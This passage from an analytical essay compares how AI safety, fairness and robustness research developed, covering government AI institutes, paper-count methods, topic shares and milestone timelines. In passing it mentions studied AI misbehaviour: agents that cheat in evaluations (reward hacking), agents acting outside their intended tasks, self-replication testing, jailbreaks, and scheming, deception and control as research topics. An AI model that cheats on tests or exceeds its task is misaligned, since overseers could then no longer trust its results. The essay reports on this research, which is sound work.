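These changes could mean that governments no longer recognized AI safety, or that the same work continued under a more acceptable label. Publications from before and after the changes are better evidence of which happened than the names are.

| | Before the 2025 change of name | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Inspect and results for five unnamed models (May 2024); joint tests with the US of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 (late 2024) | *RepliBench* (April 2025); *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025); letter to the prime minister (November 2026) |
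| United States | Draft guidance on the misuse of large models (July 2024); joint tests with Britain (late 2024) | Evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek (September 2025) and GLM-5.2 (2026); research on agents that cheat in tests; draft guidance on measuring uplift (November 2026) |

In Britain the new name had little visible effect on the research. *RepliBench* came out two months after the change, and its subject, self-replication, is about as far from ordinary computer security as the institute's work gets. The institute's leaders were still writing about loss of control in November 2026, when de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) briefed the government on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable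 systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The field also seems to have kept its official recognition. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee and asked the institute to publish it. He also wants the institute to set out new international standards before the next G20 meeting, as 10 Downing Street announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

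The American record is more mixed. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's outside research partners. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, claimed that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into a safety evaluation agency, according to MeriTalk. Yet in January 2026 he told a House hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). He seems to have objected more to NIST's old priorities than to government testing itself.

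Much of the centre's work covers problems like those *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described (Amodei et al., 2016). An agent that cheats in an evaluation, for example, is reward hacking. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST has also planned voluntary principles for incidents during training and evaluation in which capable agents act outside the task their operator intended. It has since announced a set of key practices for such incidents, which are accidents in the 2016 paper's terms.

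The more serious change came about a year after "safety" was dropped from the American centre's name. By 30 June 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its findings on leading models, and Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let it resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). In November, Associated Press also reported that publication had stopped and, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff might soften or suppress results, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

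Two weeks after that report, however, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. But a guide to method doesn't show how a particular American model performed.

An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this arrangement prevents outsiders from catching mistakes, and proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors.

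The work continued in both countries, but American researchers lost much of the benefit of it. Classified or unpublished tests may still protect the public if officials act on them, but they can't help outside researchers check a result, repeat it or develop a remedy. An institute that publishes is therefore a more important milestone for the field than one that only briefs ministers. By that measure, the British institute became more valuable to the field after 2025 and the American one less so.

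### What fairness and robustness had instead

Government scientists were testing commercial AI for fairness four years before the first AI safety institute was founded. In December 2019, NIST published a study by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of demographic effects in face recognition. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers and compared error rates by sex, age, and race or country of birth. Many algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to mistake one person for another when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white. The best algorithms showed much smaller differences, which suggested that developers could reduce the problem.

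As with AI safety institutes, developers handed over their products to NIST and government scientists measured them. But NIST tested for accuracy as well as bias, and it covered only one technology. It never had a unit for testing hiring tools, credit scores and risk assessments for bias.

NIST addressed bias in general in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Reva Schwartz and colleagues, who distinguished bias in data and calculations from bias in institutions and in human judgement. They argued that technical fixes alone would not be enough. For example, a bank might correct its training data and still discriminate because its loan officers overrule the software more often for some customers. The guidance is voluntary and gave researchers no grants or access to AI systems. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references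 to diversity, equity and inclusion from its main framework for managing AI risk.

Equality regulators have legal powers that the AI safety institutes lack, but their investigations usually start with a complaint. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) began an initiative on AI and algorithmic fairness in 2021 and then sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant discovered this when she reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. An explicit age rule is easy to prove once somebody notices it, but a model that disadvantages older people through dozens of indirect clues may never prompt such a clear complaint. The EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025.

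Britain came closer to an institute for fairness with its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government created in 2018. In 2020 the centre published a long review of bias in algorithms used for recruitment, finance, policing and local government. The centre advised ministers and worked with public bodies, but it did not routinely test companies' systems. The government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024.

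The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the European Commission opened in Seville in April 2023, is the closest match in form. Its data scientists and social scientists study the algorithms that very large online platforms and search engines use to rank and recommend content. They help the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act, which lets the Commission demand data and explanations from the companies. The centre therefore has a firmer right of access than the British institute, which relies on agreements. However, fairness is only part of its work, which also covers illegal content, harm to children and risks to elections. Its remit does not include banks' credit models or employers' hiring software.

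No government has given fairness research a true equivalent of an AI safety institute. Fairness research received official attention earlier, sometimes with more legal force, but that attention was spread across standards bodies, regulators and platform enforcement. The changes of 2025 also hurt fairness research more than safety research. Britain excluded bias from its institute's work and the US withdrew guidance, while both countries continued to test models for dangerous capabilities.

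Robustness researchers had less need for their own institute. NIST gave them a common vocabulary in 2024 with *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Apostol Vassilev, Alina Oprea and colleagues. *Adversarial Machine Learning* classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a system's life when the attack occurs. NIST expanded its coverage of attacks on generative models in 2025. Defence and intelligence agencies also wanted the research for their own use, and the NSA opened an AI Security Center in 2023.

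The AI safety institutes now also do a good deal of robustness research. When their staff look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, they are looking for a kind of adversarial example. The American centre's remit emphasises security and backdoors, so it is arguably closer to adversarial robustness than to alignment. In that sense robustness has government institutes too, but they are the same ones, so treating them as a separate milestone for each field would count them twice.

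## Counts of published papers

About one in 300 papers at the three main machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) was about AI safety in 2019, compared with about one in 12 so far in 2026. AI ethics, the wider area that includes fairness, made up 5% to 7% of papers at a larger set of conferences each year from 2020 to 2025, and safety passed it in 2025. In broader counts that include journals and all kinds of AI research, safety makes up only 2% or 3%, even with a broader definition of safety.

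A topic's share of papers is more useful than its total because AI research as a whole has grown so much. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. One of the five, IJCAI, did not meet in 2014, which slightly exaggerates the rise. Even so, a topic needed several times as many papers in 2024 to keep the same share.

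### How people find the papers to count

No journal or database category contains all AI safety papers and nothing else, so anyone counting them has to identify them first. The simplest way is to search titles and abstracts for keywords. Roytburg and Miller began with 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and tested both lists on 225 papers whose subject they already knew. The safety list matched 91% of the safety papers, with a false positive rate of 41%, while the ethics list matched 80% of the ethics papers, with a false positive rate of 56%. The safety terms included "testing" and "validation", which appear in papers on almost any topic in machine learning.

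CSET had the same difficulty when it tried to track research on trustworthy AI. Papers that use the words "safety", "reliability" and "robustness" appear throughout AI research, since engineers in most areas care about all three. Words like "interpretability" and "privacy" are concentrated in fewer areas, so they make better search terms.

Another way to count safety papers is to group papers by their citation links and then judge which clusters are about safety. This relies less on the words authors choose. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) started from a CSET map of the scientific literature. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a safety keyword and at least half were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13. They then used a random sample to estimate the share of relevant papers in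 each cluster and dropped those below 40%. The remaining eight clusters contained 15,197 papers.

CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* points out that clusters can turn up papers that lack the expected terms, but that clusters don't correspond neatly to topics. Judgements of how much of a cluster is relevant are also hard to repeat. For one cluster, on robots that learn from people, Toner and Acharya give the relevant share as 81% in their main text and 56% in their appendix.

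The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that publishes data on research trends, trained a classifier to identify AI safety articles. ETO wrote a definition of AI safety, and CSET staff labelled articles by it. Training a good classifier takes more labelled articles than people can produce, so ETO wrote simple rules based on keywords and on clues such as the year of publication. It kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they flagged an article, combined them to give rough labels to a much larger set of articles, and trained the classifier on that set. Rules that make different mistakes partly cancel each other out, but the classifier will learn any mistake that most of them share.

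The newest method is to have a language model compare each title and abstract with a written definition. The model can usually identify which sense of "alignment" an author means, which a keyword search can't. But it misses anything that appears only in the body of the paper, and its answers depend heavily on the definition in the prompt.

Roytburg and Miller filtered 102,329 papers by keyword, which left 11,831, and then with a language model, which left 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113, and they agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people, but this seems to be plain agreement, since 111 divided by 120 is 0.925. The real kappa would be somewhat lower because it allows for agreement by chance.

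### Two counts from 2026

A tracker published in 2026 with a grant from BlueDot covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. Its compilers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the AI safety class.

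*Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, covers 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics. Silva and Oduro also used DeepSeek models, but in two stages. They first ran a quick screen, with instructions to keep any doubtful papers, which left 8,374 papers on safety or ethics. They then used a longer prompt to assess how central the subject was to each paper and dropped those that treated it as a side note, leaving 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

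Both counts define safety narrowly, as work on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. Silva and Oduro chose this definition because AI companies use it in their safety policies. Their paper criticizes the definition, arguing that it treats racial harm as a matter for ethics rather than safety. They found that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

| Year | Safety papers at three conferences (tracker) | Safety papers at ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) |
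|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | Not covered |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2021–2022 | 79 (0.8%) | 126 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | 999 (8.3%) | Not covered |

The two sets of figures are very close, but they aren't independent. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR supplied 59% of the papers in the larger collection, and the definitions are nearly the same. If DeepSeek's models consistently miss certain kinds of paper, that probably affects both sets of figures.

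The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024 in both counts. Conference papers take months to write and review, so most of the 2024 papers were written in 2023 or early 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and researchers who changed topic because of it would have had their first results accepted around 2024.

The share's proportional growth is much less certain than its gain in percentage points. The tracker's compilers describe a roughly 25-fold rise since 2019, but the count for that year was nine papers. If the model missed three other papers from 2019, the rise would be 19-fold.

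Silva and Oduro tested their labels by running samples through Gemma 4, an open model from a different family. They measured agreement with kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of papers on which the two models agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On whether to keep a paper at the screening stage, the models agreed 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.94).

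The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether the subject was central enough for a paper to count, but kappa was only 0.46 (0.30 to 0.61). Kappa was low because about 77% of screened papers passed this test, and two models that each passed 77% of papers at random would still agree on about 65% of them (0.77² + 0.23²). Silva and Oduro also report a value of 0.79 for Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that is less affected by such uneven results.

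One of the two researchers then settled the disagreements by hand. On centrality, she agreed with the study's model in 29 of 34 cases. On screening, she agreed with it in only 12 of 30, and in the other 18 it had kept a paper she would have dropped. The second stage is meant to remove such papers. Nobody checked the papers the two models agreed on, so any error they shared would have gone unnoticed.

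The strictness of the second stage has a large effect on the growth rate. Silva and Oduro note that the share of safety papers after the first stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the final share in every year. They conclude that the trend doesn't depend on how generous the screen was. This is true of the trend's direction, but adding 1.5 points to both ends changes a thirteenfold rise, from 0.5% to 6.4%, into a fourfold one, from 2.0% to 7.9%. It is safer to describe the growth as a gain of about six percentage points in five years, because that holds on either count.

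### Why a broader definition gives a smaller share

ETO counts research as safety research if it focuses on making AI systems do what they should in real conditions with "minimal adverse side effects". This includes work on adversarial examples, methods for explaining a model's decisions, unwanted bias and testing deployed systems. It usually excludes privacy research and research agendas, so even *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might not qualify.

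ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 safety articles came out between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of AI research, and that yearly output grew by 312%. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, counted about 30,000 articles for 2017–2022 and also put the share at 2%. Safety research in this wide sense grew only slightly faster than the rest of AI research.

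ETO uses a wider definition but finds a smaller share than the 6% at leading conferences because the two counts divide by different totals. Silva and Oduro divided by papers at ten selective conferences, while ETO divides by all the English-language AI research it can find, including much applied work. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that roughly a tenth of that research concerns medicine. ETO's figure is also an average over six years, most of which came before the sharp rise.

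Safety papers and papers on fairness and discrimination together make up 5.7% of Silva and Oduro's collection over the whole period. ETO's definition covers both kinds, plus robustness and explanation methods, so it would give an even higher share at these conferences. Safety research, broadly defined, is evidently more common at top conferences than in AI research at large, so its share depends heavily on which papers are counted in the total.

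ETO's data now covers 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors and says these are 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. It also lists nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, a tenth of all AI articles, which implies a total of about two million. Safety's share of AI articles would then be a little under 3%.

ETO's editions aren't comparable, so this doesn't mean that the share rose from 2% to 3%. The American share of safety articles was 40% in the first edition, 30% in the second and 21% in the third, or roughly 12,000, 13,500 and 11,829 articles. The third edition replaced 2018 with 2024, a much busier year, so the American number should have risen. It probably fell because ETO had revised its data on authors' employers. ETO's *Documentation* warns that all these figures are estimates, and that they omit unpublished research and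 articles with no English title or abstract. Omitting articles with no English title or abstract makes the Chinese numbers especially doubtful.

### Robustness and reward learning

Toner and Acharya found three clusters of robustness research containing 6,154 papers, about 40% of all the papers they counted as safety research. The clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014. Output grew slowly from about 2015 and rose sharply around 2017, about three years after Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper on adversarial examples. That paper and the follow-up by Goodfellow and colleagues are the two most cited.

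The curve leaves out most of the older work on spam filters. Researchers who came to the subject through deep learning may have cited little of that work, so it could have ended up in other clusters.

Reward learning grew more evenly. Toner and Acharya's three clusters on it contain 4,039 papers, and all three belong to the study of how people and robots interact. Some of the work is on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers from a person's behaviour what reward they seem to be pursuing. For example, a car might infer from a careful driver's behaviour that she values distance from other cars more than speed, then apply that preference on roads where it has never observed her. In other work, a robot simply imitates what a person does. The most cited papers date from 2000, 2004 and 2009, well before anyone published a research programme for alignment in machine learning.

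Toner and Acharya found reward learning an awkward fit for AI safety because many researchers in the area mainly wanted robots that adapt to individual users. Today, reward learning is best known for training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Little of that work would have appeared in the clusters Toner and Acharya had drawn up by August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT was released.

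The eight clusters together made up 0.8% of the 1.9 million papers in CSET's AI clusters, so Toner and Acharya estimated that safety was under 1% of AI research. They also found a ninth cluster, of 1,268 papers, about the future of AI and its risks in general, but only about 41% of it was relevant to safety. Its most cited work was Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*, followed by *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In 2021, work called "AI safety" still shared a cluster with futurism, while robustness had several thousand papers of its own.

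ETO's *Adversarial machine learning*, one of two newer counts that cover robustness, lists 8,984 articles with Chinese authors between 2019 and 2024, or 27% of the total, which implies roughly 33,000 articles worldwide. Chinese output grew by 105% over the period, while American output fell by 9%. The total may be too high if ETO's label also includes papers on generative adversarial networks, where "adversarial" refers to a way of training image generators rather than to attacks.

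The other count covers only papers on adversarial examples. Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on attacks, kept what he called a complete list of them. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025. Researchers at Waseda have continued it with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries, which scores each new preprint by the words it uses. They include any paper that scores at least 40%, so the list contains some papers that, by the classifier's estimate, probably don't belong.

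By 1 September 2026 Waseda University had added 2,806 papers in just under a year, or about 245 a month. August's total was 226. One month is weak evidence, but these figures show no sign of the growth seen in safety papers. Research on adversarial examples looks like a large field that is no longer growing quickly, at least in the United States. Some of its researchers may also have moved to studying attacks on language models, which counts as safety research in the 2026 figures.

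### Ethics papers and the divide between the fields

Silva and Oduro found 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, compared with 1,282 safety papers in 2025. Safety's lead of 69 papers is too small to trust because the models often classified the same paper differently. The lead is much clearer at the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, which had 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers.

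Safety probably overtook fairness in 2024, a year before it passed ethics as a whole. Fairness makes up about 40% of ethics papers every year, and privacy, the next largest topic, about 22%. Based on these shares, there were between 215 and 300 fairness papers in 2023, compared with 160 on safety. In 2024 there were at most about 400 fairness papers, compared with 580 on safety.

Researchers can agree more easily on what counts as an ethics paper than on what counts as a safety paper. Silva and Oduro compared their first-stage labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers in both collections. They had classed 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27% of the safety papers as safety. They had put another 31% of the safety papers in reliability and explanation, and 32% in general machine learning. Part of the difference is deliberate, because Roytburg and Miller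 count robustness and explanation methods as safety. But any comparison between the two fields relies on a less certain count for safety than for ethics.

The seven conferences that aren't about ethics published 97.1% of the safety papers and 97.5% of all papers in the collection, so the safety figure doesn't show that safety researchers avoid ethics conferences. The collection includes no conference devoted to safety, so it can't show whether safety researchers have withdrawn into a venue of their own. In contrast, about a third of ethics papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all papers. That share fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025.

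Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data point to a real separation between safety and ethics researchers. Overall, 83.1% of ties are within one field. Among ties that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% are with another safety researcher, and the corresponding figure for ethics is 68.2%. These percentages are consistent with a network in which, of every 100 ties, 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 cross between the fields. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about 49 would have crossed.

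However, the calculation has no category for the half of the authors who had used terms from both fields. It either leaves out their ties or assigns each of these authors to one field. Leaving out their ties excludes the people most likely to connect the fields.

Roytburg and Miller also count the co-authorship steps between researchers. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffle the safety and ethics labels. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. The distance between the two groups may therefore have more to do with ethics research being scattered than with a gap between two camps.

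They also warn that collaboration between the fields depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between fields. But the figure is still 52.9% when the field labels are shuffled. Most networks of this shape depend on a few well-connected people, whatever their fields.

### What the safety papers are about

Both 2026 counts divide safety papers by topic, and interpretability comes first in both. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses before others do. Alignment training means teaching a model to behave as intended.

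| Topic | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| AI control | 9 | 2 |
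| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |

Few of the counted papers address the dangers that feature most in public debate. Dangerous-capability evaluations, deception, control and biological risk account for 28 papers (1.3%) in Silva and Oduro's count and 101 (4.3%) in the tracker. Silva and Oduro see a contradiction between the catastrophes used to justify the field in public and the papers it produces. The counts are low partly because much of this work appears in reports and preprints instead of at conferences.

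The counts differ on which topic was largest in the early years. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, whereas Silva and Oduro classify 56% of safety papers in 2020 as interpretability and related work. The counts include only 26 and 34 papers for that year, so a few borderline decisions are enough to produce the difference, but the selections evidently differ rather a lot despite the similar totals.

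Since then the emphasis has moved from understanding models to attacking and restraining them. In Silva and Oduro's count, robustness, safeguards, alignment training and the evaluation of threats together rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 (about 6 papers) to 60% in 2025 (about 770), which accounts for roughly three-fifths of the field's growth. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it means for a machine to have goals and act on them, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Its share fell because the rest of the field grew. The number of papers on it changed little, from about 6 in 2020 to about 8 in 2025, although Silva and Oduro write that it almost disappeared.

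Safety papers also vary less in their methods than ethics papers do. Almost 94% of safety papers rely on automated scores, such as the proportion of harmful requests a model refuses, and about 1% study people. Among ethics papers, 69% rely on automated scores and just over 10% study people. A safety paper can therefore show that a safeguard works on a standard set of test questions without showing that it makes anyone safer when a company uses it.

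### Who is behind the growth

The tracker's compilers also searched each paper's first page and acknowledgments for names on a list of known safety organisations, fellowships and funders, and had a language model check each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a connection to at least one of them. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 safety papers whose full text the compilers could retrieve had one.

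A percentage based on nine papers is imprecise, so a standard 95% interval around 5 out of 9 runs from about 27% to 81%. But even the bottom of that range is well above 16%, and the compilers estimate that they missed only about a tenth of the connections. A larger problem is that a fixed list of known organisations tends to miss new ones, which makes the later share look smaller. This could explain part of the fall, but hardly most of it, because about 800 of the 2026 papers have no listed backer.

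The established organisations went from 5 papers to 150, while everyone else went from 4 to about 800. Over the whole period, the fellowship programme MATS led the most papers (48), followed by the Montreal research institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Mila's number is probably inflated, because the model too readily counted papers as led by non-commercial institutes when their members had only co-written or mentored them. When any author's affiliation counts, companies come out ahead, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 papers and the next most thanked philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10.

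The growth from outside could mean that ordinary machine learning researchers have taken up safety problems, or that the term "safety" now covers work they were already doing. The term has certainly broadened in general use. In 2024 Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that it had expanded to include bias, which some people in the field criticised and others praised. This affects ETO's count, which uses the broader meaning. It affects the two narrow counts less, because in each the language model applied the same written definition to every year.

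Even with a fixed definition, wording can affect the counts, because the models judge papers by their abstracts, which authors write to appeal to reviewers. A researcher who called a method "controllable text generation" in 2019 might call the same method "alignment" in 2025, and only the second abstract is likely to count. Silva and Oduro found that 37% of safety abstracts mention no harm of any kind, and that only 11% mention harm to people. This would be expected if authors were borrowing a fashionable word, but it is also normal for technical work, since a paper on how a network stores facts doesn't need to discuss harm.

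The definitions produce some of the growth. *Whose Safety?* classifies attacks on image classifiers under reliability and attacks on language models under safety. A robustness researcher who switched from fooling image classifiers to jailbreaking chatbots in 2023 was therefore counted as a safety researcher, though her skills, colleagues and possibly motives stayed the same. Such researchers now study the systems that safety researchers worry about, so they haven't relabelled old work, but the switch doesn't show that they share those worries.

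The tracker's compilers scored every safety paper on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to it. Comparing the scores of papers with and without a known backer would show whether newcomers treat safety as their main subject or as a selling point, but nobody seems to have published that comparison. Judging by topics alone, outside researchers taking up safety work seems to account for most of the growth. Red-teaming, safeguards and alignment training are useful to any company with a chatbot, and researchers can work on them without accepting any particular view about catastrophic risk. Few outsiders have taken up control, deception or agent foundations, at least in conference papers. The compilers concluded that the field should now worry less about attracting more researchers and papers, and more about the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work.

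## Which field AI safety resembles in pace

If AI safety began in 2016, it has reached the usual milestones about as fast as robustness research and faster than fairness research. If it began in 2005, it has been slower than both. Whichever start year is used, AI safety differs from the other two fields in that governments founded institutes for it before it had a textbook or a conference of its own.

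### The milestones side by side

A lag is the number of years from a field's start to a milestone. The best start years to compare are probably 2008 for fairness, 2013 for robustness and 2016 for AI safety, because in each of those years researchers published a paper that set out technical problems for others to work on.

The table lists each date followed by the lag in years. "Take-off" is the year when the number of papers began to rise steeply. For public grants, for example, NSF and Amazon opened their fairness programme in 2019, a lag of 11 years (2019 − 2008). DARPA opened its robustness programme in the same year, a lag of 6 years (2019 − 2013). NSF opened its AI safety programme in 2023, a lag of 7 years (2023 − 2016).

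| Milestone | Fairness, from 2008 | Robustness, from 2013 | AI safety, from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop series | 2014: 6 | 2008: −5 | 2016: 0 |
| University centre | 2017: 9 | 2018: 5 | 2016: 0 |
| Course | 2017: 9 | 2019: 6 | 2018: 2 |
| Take-off | 2018: 10 | 2017: 4 | 2024: 8 |
| Textbook | 2018: 10 | 2019: 6 | 2024: 8 |
| Own conference | 2018: 10 | 2023: 10 | 2026: 10 |
| Public grants | 2019: 11 | 2019: 6 | 2023: 7 |
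| Government institute | No equivalent | None of its own | 2023: 7 |
| Average lag, leaving out institutes | 9.3 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

The first number in the robustness column is negative because security researchers were running an annual workshop five years before anyone found adversarial examples in deep networks. Without the workshop row, the averages are 9.8 years for fairness, 6.2 for robustness and 5.8 for AI safety, so AI safety is still much closer to robustness.

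Several entries are judgement calls. The fairness textbook is dated from its first online chapters, and its lag would be 15 years if only the printed book counted. The conference counted for AI safety is IASEAI's, which it shares with ethics research. Counting DARPA's 2017 programme on machines that learn would cut AI safety's lag for grants from 7 years to 1 and its average lag to 4.1 years. None of these changes would bring AI safety's pace closer to that of fairness research.

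The take-off dates are rougher than the others. The fairness date comes from *Exposing Algorithmic Discrimination and Its Consequences in Modern Society* (2023), a review of 97 papers that uncovered discrimination by algorithms. The earliest was from 2009, and the number rose substantially in 2018. The review covers documented cases rather than methods of prevention, so fairness research as a whole could have taken off a year or two earlier or later. The robustness date, 2017, comes from Toner and Acharya. It has some support from Biggio and Roli, who in December 2017 counted more than 150 preprints on defences against adversarial examples from the previous two years.

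### Moving the start year

A reasonable early date for the start of AI safety is 2005, when the Future of Humanity Institute opened. A much later one is 2020, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. Few people would say the field began then, but 2020 is a fair starting point for research on large language models, which now makes up much of the field.

| AI safety milestone | Lag from 2005 | Lag from 2016 | Lag from 2020 |
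|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop series | 11 | 0 | −4 |
| University centre (CHAI) | 11 | 0 | −4 |
| Course | 13 | 2 | −2 |
| Public grants | 18 | 7 | 3 |
| Government institute | 18 | 7 | 3 |
| Textbook | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| Take-off | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| Own conference | 21 | 10 | 6 |
| Average lag, leaving out institutes | 16 | 5 | 1 |

Depending on the start year, AI safety is the slowest of the three fields, close to robustness, or by far the fastest. Its seven milestones have an average date of 2021, so its average lag is 2021 minus the start year. A start year of 2015 or later puts it closer to robustness than to fairness. A start between 2012 and 2014 puts it closer to fairness, and an earlier start makes it slower than both. The Puerto Rico conference and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* are just on the robustness side of the 2015 cutoff.

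However, it would be unfair to use an early start date for AI safety and a late one for robustness. Robustness has an average lag of 13.6 years when counted from its own early start, the 2004 work on spam filters, compared with 16 years for AI safety from 2005. With late dates for both fields, the averages are 4.6 and 5.0 years. The two fields are therefore fairly close as long as both use the same kind of date. The choice of date matters less for fairness, which has an average lag of 9.3 years from 2008 and 6.3 from 2011.

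Robustness and AI safety each have start years that are far apart, for much the same reason. In both fields, a small group worked on the subject for about a decade before a larger group arrived from mainstream machine learning and began dating the field from its own first papers. Biggio and Roli called it a misconception that research on attack and defence began with the discovery of adversarial examples, and complained that the newcomers were rediscovering phenomena the older group already knew well. Seven years later, *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) still described that discovery as the beginning.

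Measuring from the first workshop series instead avoids the dispute. Fairness researchers had their own conference 4 years after that, AI safety researchers 10 years after, and robustness researchers 15. In the same order, the gaps are 5, 7 and 11 years for public grants, and 4, 8 and 9 years for take-off. On this measure AI safety lies between the other two fields, closer to fairness on grants but closer to robustness on take-off. But the first workshop is also a poor starting point, because a few enthusiasts can organise one whenever they like.

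### The order of the milestones

Mullins described fields as starting with a network of researchers and gaining formal posts and publications later. If that is right, AI safety, fairness and robustness should reach their milestones in a similar order, and they roughly do. A workshop series was the first milestone in all three fields, though in AI safety it was tied with a university centre.

The seven milestones that all three fields have reached make 21 pairs, such as "textbook and public grants". AI safety and fairness reached the milestones in the same order in 13 pairs and in the opposite order in 3. The other 5 pairs can't be compared because at least one of the two fields reached both milestones in the same year. The counts are the same for AI safety and robustness, so the order of milestones doesn't show which field AI safety resembles more.

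AI safety and fairness reached three pairs of milestones in different orders, and all three pairs involve public grants. Grants came last in fairness, but in AI safety they came before the textbook, the take-off in papers and the conference. AI safety and robustness also differ on three pairs, all involving the take-off. Robustness researchers published a lot of papers before they had a centre, a course or a grant programme, while AI safety had all three before its take-off.

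These counts leave out government institutes, which are the biggest difference between the fields. Britain and the United States had AI safety institutes a year before the first comprehensive AI safety textbook and three years before the first independent conference with published proceedings. Neither fairness nor robustness followed that order. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation dates from 2018, the same year as the first fairness conference and the first chapters of the fairness textbook. It came before the printed textbook, but it was mainly an advisory body. The NSA opened its AI Security Center in 2023, four years after robustness had a textbook and the same year it got a conference.

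Frickel and Gross's theory fits this part of the history better than Mullins's stages because it allows outside support to arrive before the usual scholarly institutions. This early support affects the research. In an older field, officials who need a test can take one from methods that scholars have debated for years. The staff of the AI safety institutes had to write many of their own tests while the field's two main textbooks still differed widely in how much space they gave to alignment. Official tests may therefore influence what later textbooks treat as the core of the subject.

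### The case for fairness

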